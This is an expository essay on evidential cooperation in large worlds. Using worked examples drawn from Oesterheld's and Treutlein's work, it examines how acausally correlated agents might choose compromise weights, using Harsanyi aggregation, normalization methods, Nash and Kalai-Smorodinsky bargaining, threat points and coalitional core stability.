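# Which compromise? Bargaining and weighting in evidential cooperation in large worlds

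## Why cooperating with distant agents requires choosing a compromise

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal about how agents with different values could benefit one another without communicating or physically affecting each other. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld argued that an agent should act partly on the values of distant agents who reason as it does, because doing so is evidence that they act partly on its values. Early writings call the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, or MSR. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on reducing suffering, published the paper, though ECL is not currently among its research priorities, according to CLR's *Overview* of the literature.

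In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) defines ECL as the view that anyone who accepts the right kind of decision theory ought to "pursue a compromise among values" of agents who decide similarly. A compromise here is a plan for how far each agent promotes each set of values. Many such plans exist, and they divide the benefits differently. One objection to ECL is that the argument for cooperating does not determine which plan to choose.

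### The argument for cooperating

ECL starts from the size of the universe. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* explains that light from beyond the observable region has not had time to reach Earth. The universe may therefore extend further than we can see. If it is large enough, it probably contains other agents who think about decisions much as some humans do. Their decisions are correlated, so one agent's decision is evidence about what the others decide. These agents may still want quite different things, since agents can reason alike without sharing values.

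The agents must also care about what happens far away. Oesterheld imagines someone who wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which she values at 1 unit, or build a flourishing society that distant agents with other values would rate at 100. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things but also neglected misery, which the art lover could easily relieve. Each would do better if both promoted the values that are easiest to promote where they live, but neither can observe or reward the other.

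To explain why either of them would help, Oesterheld adapts a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to one another. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, and answering D adds $5 to one's own. Each player cares only about her own money. If all answer C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38; if all answer D, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

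Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only the effects of her action. Her letter cannot change the other letters, so she answers D, which earns her $5 more whatever the others write. If all twenty players reason this way, each gets $5. Under evidential decision theory, she also considers what her choice indicates about the other players' choices. The organizer has told the players that they think alike about puzzles of this sort, so her answering C is a reason to expect more Cs from the others. If it raises the probability of a C from each other player by *p*, she expects to gain $38 × *p* and gives up $5, so cooperating is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 13 percent.

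The threshold falls as the number of players grows, which is why the size of the universe matters. Oesterheld points out that if cooperating makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, one should expect ten million more cooperators. He thinks the argument works under most decision theories that count more than causal effects, not only evidential decision theory. But it also requires correlation with agents whose values differ, and DiGiovanni doubts that this correlation is strong enough.

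The letter game has an easy answer because the players' positions are identical. If they all reason alike, the only outcomes worth considering are all twenty choosing C and all twenty choosing D. They all rank these the same way, so they don't have to decide how to divide the gains.

### Dividing an unequal cake

In a second game, which Oesterheld calls "superrational cake cutting", three strongly correlated players have different tastes and different holdings of vanilla and strawberry cakes. Each may send any amount to the others, once, without communicating. In the table, *v* and *s* are the numbers of vanilla and strawberry cakes a player eats. The last column gives a division that is not in Oesterheld's paper.

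| Player | Utility | Owns at the start | Keeps her own cake | Oesterheld's division | Another division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*v* + *s* | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry | 3 | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry: 5 | 2 vanilla: 4 |
| 2 | *v* + 4*s* | 3 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry: 4 | 1.5 strawberry: 6 |
| 3 | *v* + *s* | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 vanilla: 2 | 2 vanilla, 0.5 strawberry: 2.5 |

Everyone gains under both divisions. Player 1 prefers Oesterheld's, which gives the players (5, 4, 2), while players 2 and 3 prefer the other, which gives them (4, 6, 2.5).

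Correlation gives much less guidance here than it did with the letters. Suppose player 1 sends her strawberry cake to player 2. She may take this as evidence that player 2 does something similar, but player 2 has no strawberry cake, so "something similar" might mean sending one cake or sending all three cakes of the flavor she likes less. In principle, an evidential decision theorist should pick the action with the best expected result given that she takes it. Oesterheld grants that nobody can feasibly compute those expectations when the players' situations differ.

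Oesterheld therefore looks for a substitute, a single compromise utility function that all the players adopt as their goal. *Universes can specialize*, a more recent essay on the same gains, first describes universes trading in a market, then allows that cooperation might look more like everyone adopting one aggregate utility function.

### What a compromise can look like

A utility function represents one agent's preferences and has no unit in common with anyone else's. Multiplying player 2's utilities by 100, or adding a constant to them, would not change any of her choices, including those between gambles. So we can't conclude that player 2 gains more from the second division just because it gives her three extra units and player 1 only one.

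Each player can, however, compare a division with what she would get without a compromise. This no-deal outcome is called the disagreement point in the literature. In the cake game it is (3, 3, 1), assuming that everyone would otherwise keep her own cake, but the right baseline for distant civilizations is disputed.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Oesterheld's division is not Pareto optimal. Player 3 likes both flavors equally, so player 1 can swap her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, which moves the utilities from (5, 4, 2) to (6, 4, 2). That improved division is Pareto optimal, but so is (4, 6, 2.5), so the players can still disagree about how to divide the cakes.

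To narrow down the compromise function, Oesterheld turns to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose the function ranks gambles in the orderly way that an individual's utility function does. Suppose also that it respects unanimity: whenever every agent likes gamble P at least as much as gamble Q, the function ranks P at least as high as Q. Then, up to scale, it must be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities,

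*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

for some weights λ, none of them negative.

The theorem specifies the form of the compromise but not the weights. Oesterheld acknowledges that it even permits an agent to put all the weight on her own values. Setting every weight to 1 does not solve the problem. In the cake game, the plain sum of the three utilities is highest when player 1 eats all the vanilla and player 2 all the strawberry. Player 3 then gets nothing, which is worse than the one cake she started with. If we write her utility as 5*v* + 5*s*, which describes the same preferences, the plain sum is highest when she eats everything. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the scales, which amounts to choosing the weights. Different rules for choosing them favor different agents.

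A weighted sum has a practical advantage for agents who cannot talk to each other. Many utility functions are additively separable, meaning they add up separate contributions from each part of the universe. If *a*ⱼ is what agent *j* does in her own region, then agent *i*'s utility has the form *u*ᵢ₁(*a*₁) + … + *u*ᵢₙ(*a*ₙ). Total utilitarians, who add up well-being everywhere, have utilities of this kind. Average utilitarians do not, because for them the value of one more happy life depends on how happy everyone else is. Oesterheld proves that when all the agents' utilities are additively separable, the compromise function is too. Each agent can then maximize it in her own region without guessing what the others are doing.

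### Why everyone must use the same weights

Oesterheld also argued that all the agents should use the same weights. If each agent gave extra weight to her own values, they would still have reason to trade with one another, so they would be missing some of the possible gains. The 2017 paper gives no formal proof of this. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) proves it for additively separable utilities. The report models ECL as a bargaining problem, although the agents do not actually bargain.

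Treutlein illustrates the mechanism with an example in which Alice has 10 units of a resource, Bob has 5, and both can spend on either person's goals. Each unit spent on Alice's goals gives her 1 unit of utility. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns, so when either person spends *x* on them, he gets √(2*x*) units of utility. Without a deal, each spends everything on their own goals, so Alice gets 10 units of utility and Bob gets about 3.16.

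At that point their exchange rates are far apart. If Alice put half a unit of resources toward Bob's goals, he would gain 1 unit of utility and she would lose 0.5. If Bob moved one unit of resources from his goals to hers, she would gain 1 and he would lose about 0.33. Both would be better off if they both did this. Whenever their exchange rates differ, some pair of moves like this benefits both. An agent who maximizes a weighted sum shifts resources until her exchange rate matches the ratio of her weights, so two agents reach the same exchange rate only if they use the same weights.

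Treutlein's formulas give the following results when Alice's utility always has weight 1 and the weight on Bob's varies:

| Weight on Bob's utility | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 3.16 |
| Alice uses 1, Bob uses 2.83 | 10.5 | 3.83 |
| Both use 1.6 | 12.44 | 3.2 |
| Both use 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Both use 2.2 | 10.16 | 4.4 |

When Alice uses a weight of 1 and Bob uses 2.83, each favors their own side. Both still do better than they would with no deal, but they would do better still if they both used a weight of 2.

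Treutlein's Theorem 6 gives the general result for agents who each act in their own region to maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If all agents use the same positive weights, the overall outcome is Pareto optimal. The regional sums add up to the overall sum, so maximizing each one maximizes the total. Any change that benefited someone and harmed no one would raise the total above its maximum. If at least two agents use weights in different proportions, and the boundaries of what the agents can produce are smooth, the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

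The loss from using different weights can be small, though the theorem does not measure it. If Alice uses a weight of 1.6 and Bob uses 2.2, Alice gets 11.3 and Bob gets 3.8. A common weight of about 1.92 would give Alice the same and Bob 3.85. Wider mismatches do more harm. If Alice uses 2.2 and Bob uses 2.83, Alice gets 8.58, which is less than she would get with no deal.

The boundary's smoothness also matters. At a sharp corner, slightly different weights lead to the same choice, so small disagreements about weights don't matter. On a flat stretch, the same weights can allow several choices, and the boundary in the cake game consists of flat stretches. If the three players have weights of 2, 1 and 4, the weighted sum reaches its maximum of 24 at (6, 4, 2), at (4, 6, 2.5), and also at (8, 8, 0), where player 3 gets nothing. Players who agreed on these weights would still not know which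 cakes to send. Oesterheld noticed that without such ties, each flavor goes entirely to one player and at least one player gets no cake. Treutlein thinks such ties are unlikely outside toy examples, because the flat stretches of different agents would have to line up exactly.

### The objection

ECL does not single out one correct compromise. With smooth boundaries, an agent who departs from the weights that all the others use forgoes gains from trade, but this is true for any common set of positive weights. A reader commenting on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on norms among civilizations that never interact, instead takes ECL to imply "one optimal compromise morality" and adds that anyone who deviates from it forgoes such gains. In Alice and Bob's case, every common weight between about 1.58 and 2.24 yields a Pareto optimal outcome that both prefer to no deal. Alice wants the lowest weight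 in that range and Bob the highest.

Defenders of ECL concede that there is a problem. The FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes uncertainty about which cooperation point to pick as "a real challenge to ECL", though one that in its authors' view lowers the expected value of acting on ECL without undermining the framework. The objection runs as follows:

1. To collect the full gains from cooperation, correlated agents must all use the same weights, at least where the boundaries of what they can produce are smooth.
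2. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Treutlein's supplies those weights, and different weights favor different agents.
3. The agents cannot talk, so they cannot negotiate a set of weights.

Therefore, an agent who fully accepts the case for cooperating still does not know which compromise to act on, unless something other than negotiation leads all the agents to the same one.

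## Setting the weights when agents differ in number and resources

Agents who cannot negotiate might still arrive at the same weights if they all use the same rule. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for combining different people's preferences. Most of these rules produce the same weights as one another when everyone's position is identical, but not when the agents who hold one set of values are more numerous or have more resources than those who hold another.

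Treutlein's two-kinds example shows how they differ. A very large number of agents each control one region, and all have the same resources. Three quarters of them hold one set of values and one quarter hold another. An agent can produce *a* units of utility for the majority's values and *b* units for the minority's in her own region, as long as *a*² + *b*² is at most 1, so returns diminish. For example, an agent who has been producing (1, 0) can switch to about (0.9, 0.44), which reduces utility for the majority's values by a tenth of a unit and increases it for the minority's by almost half a unit.

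Let *x* and *y* be the average utility per region that the majority's and the minority's values receive. Without a deal, each agent works only for its own values, which gives (0.75, 0.25). If all the agents use the same weights, they all make the same choice, so the result lies on the curve *x*² + *y*² = 1. When the majority's values have *r* times the weight of the minority's, *x* is *r* times *y*. The majority and the minority both do better than without a deal when *r* is between about 1.13 and 3.87. Treutlein works out one compromise for this example, and we calculated the figures for the others.

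### Equal weights and range normalization

Harsanyi favored giving everyone's utility equal weight. Oesterheld mentions the argument that equal weights seem reasonable to someone who does not yet know which agent she will be or what resources she will have. But as the cake game showed, equal weights mean nothing until we fix the scale of each utility function. Range normalization does this by setting each function's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1.

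In the two-kinds example, both utilities run from 0 to 1, so range normalization gives the two sets of values the same weight. The result is (0.71, 0.71). The minority gets almost three times what it would get without a deal, but the majority gets less than the 0.75 it would get without one, so its members would do better to stay out. Giving each agent equal weight instead gives the majority's values three times the weight of the minority's. The result is then (0.95, 0.32), which is better for both groups than no deal.

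Setting weights by counting agents does not help when the agents differ in wealth. Oesterheld imagines a compromise between a beggar and a millionaire who have different preferences. If both sets of preferences get equal weight, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and receives little in return.

Range normalization can also favor one agent over another with equal resources. In another of Oesterheld's cases, one agent cares far more about a rarely attainable state of the world than about anything else. The other divides all states into good and bad and is indifferent between states within each class. Most decisions affect the chance of a state the second agent considers good but barely change the first agent's utility, so the compromise mostly serves the second agent.

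MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, raise the same objection using the case of a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Sophie gives 1 percent credence to a theory that forbids all lying and 99 percent to a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalization makes a lie as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second. She therefore may not lie to a murderer to save her family, and still could not if her credence in the first theory were a tiny fraction of 1 percent.

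### Variance normalization

Range normalization has trouble in these cases because it uses only the best and worst options. Variance normalization uses all the options, rescaling the utility functions so that each has the same variance across them. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend it as the best way for a person to give an "equal say" in her decisions to theories she finds equally credible.

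One of their arguments is geometric. With *n* options, a utility function is a list of *n* numbers, or a point in *n*-dimensional space. A function that assigns every option the same number has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a utility function's influence by its distance from the nearest such function. If we use ordinary distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. But the argument depends on how we measure distance, and one alternative leads back to range normalization.

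In their other argument, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord extend the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one vote decides an election when all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. They also count how much the voter gains when her vote is decisive. They prove that variance normalization is the only method that equalizes voting power in this sense. Oesterheld had called Cotton-Barratt's earlier version of this work a promising line of research.

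Treutlein objects that an equal say does not ensure that everyone gains. In his counterexample, two players each have two actions, and the four outcomes give them utilities of (0, 0), (−1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−4, 2). If both pursue their own goals, they get (0, 0). If we treat the four outcomes as equally likely, the two players' utilities have the same variance, so normalization does not change their relative scale. The outcome with the highest total is (−1, 3), which leaves player 1 worse off than with no deal.

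The counterexample violates an assumption of Treutlein's model, that some outcome is better for everyone than no deal. Player 1 cannot get more than 0 in any outcome, so he cannot gain from any deal. An agent in his position would have no reason to take part in ECL.

But the objection also applies to the two-kinds example, where both sides can gain. If we count all achievable combinations of *x* and *y* as equally likely, the two utilities have the same variance. Variance normalization then gives (0.71, 0.71), just as range normalization does, and the majority loses. If we count only the combinations that leave neither side worse off than no deal, the majority's utility varies less and so gets more weight, which gives (0.88, 0.47), and both sides gain. The choice of options to average over therefore matters as much as the choice to normalize by variance. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord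 would use a person's prior probabilities of facing different options, and they acknowledge that combining several people's preferences requires a single set of probabilities for all of them.

Their principle also fits moral uncertainty better than it fits ECL, because an agent who expects to lose from a compromise can go back to pursuing her own values, while a moral theory cannot opt out of someone's deliberation.

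### Equal gains

Oesterheld's own proposal is to choose the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. In its simplest form, agent *i*'s gain is

E[*u*ᵢ | compromise] − E[*u*ᵢ | no compromise],

where E stands for the expected value. In the two-kinds example this gives (0.91, 0.41), a gain of 0.16 for each side.

This rule still requires comparing one agent's units with another's. Doubling all the minority's utilities would not change its preferences, but equalizing the gains would then lead to (0.94, 0.34) in the original units. Both sides would still gain, which Oesterheld considers an advantage over adding up utilities: a mistaken comparison changes how the agents divide the gains but leaves no one worse off than without a compromise.

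Oesterheld also says that the criterion is underspecified. It is unclear what to compare the compromise with, and the simple formula doesn't account for how common or powerful each set of values is. If an agent knows that others with her values have already joined, she may gain nothing more by joining herself. Oesterheld suggests that gains should perhaps be proportional to the resources that each set of values contributes, and mentions the Shapley value, a standard measure of each participant's contribution to a group, as a possible model. In the two-kinds example, giving the majority three times the minority's gain leads to (0.95, 0.32), the same result as weighting all agents equally.

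Suitable weights may not exist. In the cake game, no set of weights reliably benefits all three players. Oesterheld suspects that the criterion can be met when small changes in the weights produce only small changes in what everyone expects to get. This condition holds in the two-kinds example but not in the cake game, where a small change in the weights can send all the cake of one flavor to a different player.

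The gains also depend on what the agents know when they calculate them. Oesterheld describes two agents who will each get to press one button on a distant cake machine. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. The machine makes only one flavor, and they will learn which before they press. Each can send cake to himself or 20 percent more cake to the other. Suppose that a press sends one cake to oneself, that the preferred flavor is worth 2 and the other 1, and that both flavors are equally likely:

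| Plan | What each agent expects before learning the flavor |
|---|---|
| Each sends cake to himself | 1.5 |
| Both choose new weights after learning the flavor, and each sends cake to the other | 1.8 |
| Both keep equal weights, and all the cake goes to the one who prefers that flavor | 2.2 |

Equal weights are best for both in advance, but whoever dislikes the flavor will end up with nothing. Oesterheld therefore recommends committing to the weights before learning such facts, though he doubts that the weights in ECL would change much once the agents have taken a few basic factors into account. Treutlein replies that even agents who commit early have some beliefs about what they stand to gain, and will join only if the compromise looks beneficial on those beliefs.

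### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

Bargaining theory offers rules that use the no-deal outcome but do not depend on anyone's units. Let *d*ᵢ be agent *i*'s utility with no deal. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

among outcomes that leave nobody worse off than no deal. Doubling one agent's utilities doubles the product for every outcome, so the same outcome still comes first. For Alice and Bob, who have 10 and 5 units of resources, Treutlein calculates that Alice should spend about 8.15 units on her own goals and Bob should spend about 3.15 units on hers. This is what they would do if both used a weight of about 1.92 on Bob's utility.

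The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. If *b*ᵢ is the best that agent *i* could get, it is the Pareto optimal outcome at which

(*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) / (*b*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)

is the same for every agent. In the two-kinds example, the best deals for each side that leave the other no worse off would give the majority 0.97 and the minority 0.66. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is then about (0.87, 0.48), and both sides get 57 percent of their largest possible gain. Treutlein's version takes the best payoff from all feasible outcomes, including those that leave the other side worse off than no deal. This makes both ideals 1 and leads to (0.84, 0.53).

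Both solutions can be seen as versions of Oesterheld's criterion that also choose the units. Kalai-Smorodinsky equalizes gains after measuring each agent's gain as a fraction of the largest she could get. On a smooth boundary, the weighted sum that leads to the Nash solution weights each agent in inverse proportion to her gain, so all the weighted gains are equal. The LessWrong post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes both solutions as "collective normalisations", in which an agent cannot work out the scale for her own utility function without knowing the others' utility functions.

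Both solutions are Pareto optimal, are unaffected by changes of units, and treat agents in symmetrical positions alike. They differ in how they respond when the available outcomes change. Nash's solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that if some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing this axiom with monotonicity also singles out a unique solution for two players. Monotonicity requires that if new outcomes raise the best that one agent could get and leave the others' best unchanged, that agent does not end up with less.

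Suppose the minority could get no more than 0.5. The Nash solution would stay at (0.88, 0.48), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move to (0.90, 0.43) because the minority's largest possible gain would be smaller. Treutlein is not convinced that an agent with better possibilities deserves a better deal, and prefers the Nash solution.

### Counting agents who share values

Treutlein's main example against Kalai-Smorodinsky has three agents, two of whom have the same utility function. Without a deal they get (2, 2, 1), and cooperating creates one more unit of utility to divide between the pair's shared goal and the third agent's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits the unit in half and gives (2.5, 2.5, 1.5), just as it would if the pair were a single agent. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the three agents' gains, so it counts the pair's gain twice. If the shared goal receives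 *g*, the product is *g* × *g* × (1 − *g*), which is largest when *g* is two thirds, giving (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). (Treutlein's report mistakenly prints 2.3 for the third agent.) Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is right because two of the three agents hold the shared goal.

So it matters who counts as a separate party. A review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) credits the economist Ehud Kalai with noticing that a player can often get more under Nash's solution by pretending to be several players. In the two-kinds example, the Nash solution is (0.88, 0.48) if each set of values counts as one party. If each agent counts as a party instead, there are three majority agents for every minority agent, and the Nash solution maximizes (*x* − 0.75)³ × (*y* − 0.25).

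The exponents work as weights. In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) proved that dropping Nash's symmetry axiom and keeping the others gives exactly the solutions that arise from copying the players in a symmetric problem. Applying Nash's original rule to every agent separately therefore gives a population-weighted Nash solution.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached a similar rule in 1972 for two players who are uncertain about each other. Each player may be one of several types, and a type's exponent is its prior probability, meaning its probability before anyone learns their own type. Under one of their axioms, if a type is split into two that have the same options and preferences and together are as probable as the original, each new type should get what the original got. Using the probabilities as exponents ensures this. If a type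 with probability 0.75 is split into types with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, the product is unchanged because (*x* − *d*)^0.5 × (*x* − *d*)^0.25 = (*x* − *d*)^0.75. With an exponent of 1 for every type, the split would count the same gain twice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out the same advantage when the exponents are a person's credences in moral theories.

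Treutlein adopts these weights for ECL, although Harsanyi and Selten's proof covers only two players. In the two-kinds example they give (0.92, 0.39). The full set of results is as follows:

| Rule | Majority gets | Minority gets | Majority's weight relative to the minority's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Equal weight for each set of values | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.87 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
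| Nash, one party for each set of values | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| Equal gains, in the original units | 0.91 | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| Nash, weighted by population | 0.92 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Equal weight for each agent | 0.95 | 0.32 | 3 |

In this example, the choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky makes almost no difference, while the choice between counting agents and counting sets of values matters much more. Giving each agent equal weight favors the majority most, but the result depends on the units of utility. If we halved the minority's utilities, this rule would leave the minority with 0.16 in the original units, less than it gets with no deal. The population-weighted Nash solution would not change.

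Weighting by population leaves open how to treat differences in resources. Suppose each set of values has one adherent, and one adherent can produce three times as much of either kind of utility as the other. The curve and the no-deal outcome are the same as in the two-kinds example. Counting agents now gives (0.88, 0.48), while exponents proportional to resources give (0.92, 0.39). One argument for counting agents is that the no-deal outcome already reflects the richer agent's advantage. But if the richer agent were replaced by three agents with the same values and a third of its resources each, counting agents would move the compromise to (0.92, 0.39), even though the values and what can be produced would be the same.

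Treutlein says that the standard symmetry axiom can require equal treatment of agents whose contributions differ, and thinks that contributions should matter for fairness. Treutlein accounts for contributions by examining whether some agents would do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating among themselves, not by building contributions into the exponents.

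## Choosing the no-deal outcome and keeping every group in the agreement

Most rules for dividing the gains start from what each agent would get with no deal. In an ordinary negotiation this is usually clear. If a house sale falls through, the buyer keeps her money and the seller keeps the house. In ECL the agents don't talk to each other. Treutlein points out that each agent only chooses an action in light of what it indicates about the others, so it is unclear what "no compromise" means.

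The choice of no-deal outcome affects the result considerably. In the two-kinds example, the Nash bargaining solution with one party for each set of values gives (0.88, 0.48) when the no-deal outcome is (0.75, 0.25). If no deal meant that nobody produced anything for anyone, the same rule would give (0.71, 0.71), and the majority would do better on its own.

### What would happen without a compromise

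The obvious baseline is that everyone pursues their own values. Treutlein finds it plausible because agents whose decisions were not correlated would act this way. This baseline is also easy to identify when utilities are additively separable, because an agent's best action in her own region then doesn't depend on what the others do in theirs.

Oesterheld suggests that an agent deciding whether to cooperate should compare what she expects if she cooperates with what she expects if she defects, because her choice doesn't settle whether everyone compromises or nobody does. Suppose her cooperation raises the probability that the others carry out the compromise from 20 to 80 percent. If her own contribution is negligible, her expected gain is 60 percent of the difference in value to her between the compromise and everyone pursuing their own values.

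If that percentage is the same for everyone, the equal-gains rule picks the same compromise as before. If it is lower for some agents, the rule gives them a larger share to compensate. The Nash solution stays the same either way because it does not depend on anyone's units. Oesterheld warns that these expectations are difficult to calculate in practice.

His other suggestion is to leave out one agent at a time and measure her gain as the difference between the full compromise and a compromise among all the others that gives her utility no weight. With only two parties, leaving one out is the same as having everyone pursue their own values, because the remaining party has nobody to cooperate with. With three or more, the others may keep cooperating without her, which can leave her better or worse off than if everyone had pursued their own values.

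### Threats

Nash proposed a more aggressive baseline in 1953. Each player first commits to an action to carry out if there is no agreement. The players then receive the Nash bargaining solution calculated from those actions. This rewards a player for choosing an action that lowers the other player's no-deal payoff more than their own. The threat point is the no-deal outcome at which neither player can improve their final share by committing to a different action.

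Treutlein gives an example in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Bottom | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If both players pursue their own interests, they choose Bottom and Middle and get (3, 3). With that baseline, the Nash solution is (4, 4). But player 2 can do better by committing to Right, which costs player 2 one unit and player 1 six. Player 1's best reply is still Bottom, so the threat point is (−3, 2). The Nash solution is now (2.5, 4.75), which is worse for player 1 than the (3, 3) they would reach with no agreement and no threats. (Treutlein's report gives the solution as (5.5, 2.75), but those are the gains over the threat point.)

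Threats matter only if agents can do more harm to each other's values than they would by pursuing their own. In the two-kinds example they cannot, because an agent who works only for her own values already produces nothing for the others.

Treutlein gives several reasons to doubt that threats matter in ECL. A threat requires committing to an action that the agent would not otherwise want to take, and humans often cannot make such commitments credibly. It also seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion, in which case they should not use the threatened outcome as the baseline for measuring their gains. Finally, nobody in ECL issues explicit threats.

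These reasons are not conclusive. Nobody in ECL bargains explicitly either, and Treutlein allows that threats might be relevant for the same reason that bargaining theory is. Agents could also coherently expect one another to settle on the threat-based solution, so consistency alone does not rule it out. Calling something extortion assumes what would have happened by default, so we can't determine the baseline from a ban on extortion alone.

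### What the agents know when they agree

Even if we settle what happens without a deal, agents may value that outcome differently before and after they learn about their situation. In Oesterheld's cake-machine case, both agents expect to gain from equal weights before they learn the flavor. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, they know that equal weights give the agent who prefers vanilla 4.4 instead of 2, and the other agent nothing instead of 1.

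Oesterheld calls weights "updateless" if agents choose them as though they had not yet learned such facts. Treutlein requires that the deal look good on prior beliefs, which limits when agents would accept such weights. Suppose the agent who prefers strawberry initially thinks the machine makes strawberry with probability *q*. She expects 4.4*q* under equal weights and 1 + *q* with no deal, so she has reason to accept only if *q* is above about 29 percent. If *q* is below 37.5 percent, she would rather wait and choose new weights once she knows the flavor.

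CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* raises a related difficulty with an example of two brothers sharing a pizza, one of whom is hungrier and likes pizza more. If they had made an agreement before either knew which brother that would be, they might have given him a larger share. But agents thinking about ECL may never have been that uncertain about who would benefit. Even someone who has thought little about different value systems probably has a rough idea of whether updateless weights would favor her own. If she commits because she expects to benefit, that is not much evidence that agents who expect to lose will commit too.

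Oesterheld thinks such hunches should carry little weight, because a reliable one would require knowing what decisions cooperators face throughout the universe and how those decisions affect different values. This gives an agent good reason not to trust her hunch, but the hunch could still weaken the correlation if it influences her decision.

### Groups that could leave

So far, a deal has only had to make each agent better off than no deal would. That is enough in a bargaining game, where one refusal returns everyone to the no-deal outcome. In ECL, however, some agents could ignore the rest and compromise among themselves. Treutlein therefore says ECL is a coalitional game, in which any group can split off. The core is the set of outcomes from which no group could make all its members better off by splitting off.

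In one of Treutlein's examples, player 3 can do little for the other two players. The table shows how much utility each action gives each player.

| Action | Who can take it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue own values | Any player | 3 for that player |
| Help players 1 and 2 | Player 1 or player 2 | 2.5 for each of those two |
| Help players 1 and 2 | Player 3 | 0.5 for each of those two |
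| Help all three | Player 1 or player 2 | 2 for everyone |

If all three players pursue their own values, each gets 3. The Nash solution is (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), so everyone gains, and player 3, the weak partner, gains most. But players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by helping only one another, so both do better by leaving player 3 out. They also do better that way than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which is (4.5, 4.5, 5).

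The outcome (5, 5, 3) is in the core. By our calculation, player 3, the weak partner, gets exactly 3 in every core outcome and so gains nothing from a stable agreement.

In a second example, player 3 is a bystander who benefits when the other two players pursue their own values but not when they cooperate with each other.

| Action | Who can take it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue own values | Player 1 or player 2 | 5 for that player and 5 for the bystander |
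| Pursue own values | The bystander | 5 for the bystander |
| Help players 1 and 2 | Player 1 or player 2 | 4 for each of those two |
| Help all three | Player 1 or player 2 | 3 for each of those two and 6 for the bystander |

If all three players pursue their own values, they get (5, 5, 15). If players 1 and 2 instead help all three, they get (6, 6, 17), which is better for everyone and is the Nash solution. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by helping only each other, which leaves player 3 with 5. Every outcome that gives player 3 at least 15 gives players 1 and 2 a reason to leave the agreement.

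Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the outcome where everyone pursues their own values as the baseline. That baseline assumes that without a deal with the bystander, players 1 and 2 won't cooperate with each other either, even though they have good reason to cooperate.

### A baseline that allows for groups

What a group can get by leaving depends on how the remaining agents respond. If they could respond with threats, they might deter anyone from leaving. Treutlein makes the milder assumption that the remaining agents may form groups of their own, and that each group may choose whichever of its Pareto optimal compromises is worst for those who left. But no group may give up a benefit to its own members to hurt someone else.

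Treutlein proves in Theorem 65 that, under this assumption, the core always contains at least one outcome if utilities are additively separable. The proof uses a 1967 result by the economist Herbert Scarf. Separability helps because an agent who could join several groups can divide her efforts among them, and the benefits add up. It is unknown whether stable outcomes exist when some agents' utilities are not separable, as with average utilitarians.

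In the bystander example, (8, 8, 5) is in the core in this sense. The bystander cannot do better by leaving, because players 1 and 2 may keep cooperating with each other.

Treutlein suggests a new baseline along these lines, in which an agent's no-deal payoff is the most she can get by acting alone when everyone else responds in the worst way the assumption allows. In the bystander example this gives (5, 5, 5). Oesterheld's idea of leaving out one agent at a time gives the same payoffs if the remaining agents weight their utilities equally.

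Both examples show that the Nash solution can be unstable with this baseline, although Treutlein says the baseline guarantees a stable bargaining solution. In the weak-partner example, the new baseline is still (3, 3, 3), so the Nash solution remains (4.33, 4.33, 5.67) and players 1 and 2 still do better without player 3. In the bystander example, the Nash solution moves from (6, 6, 17) to (7, 7, 11), but players 1 and 2 can still get 8 each by leaving.

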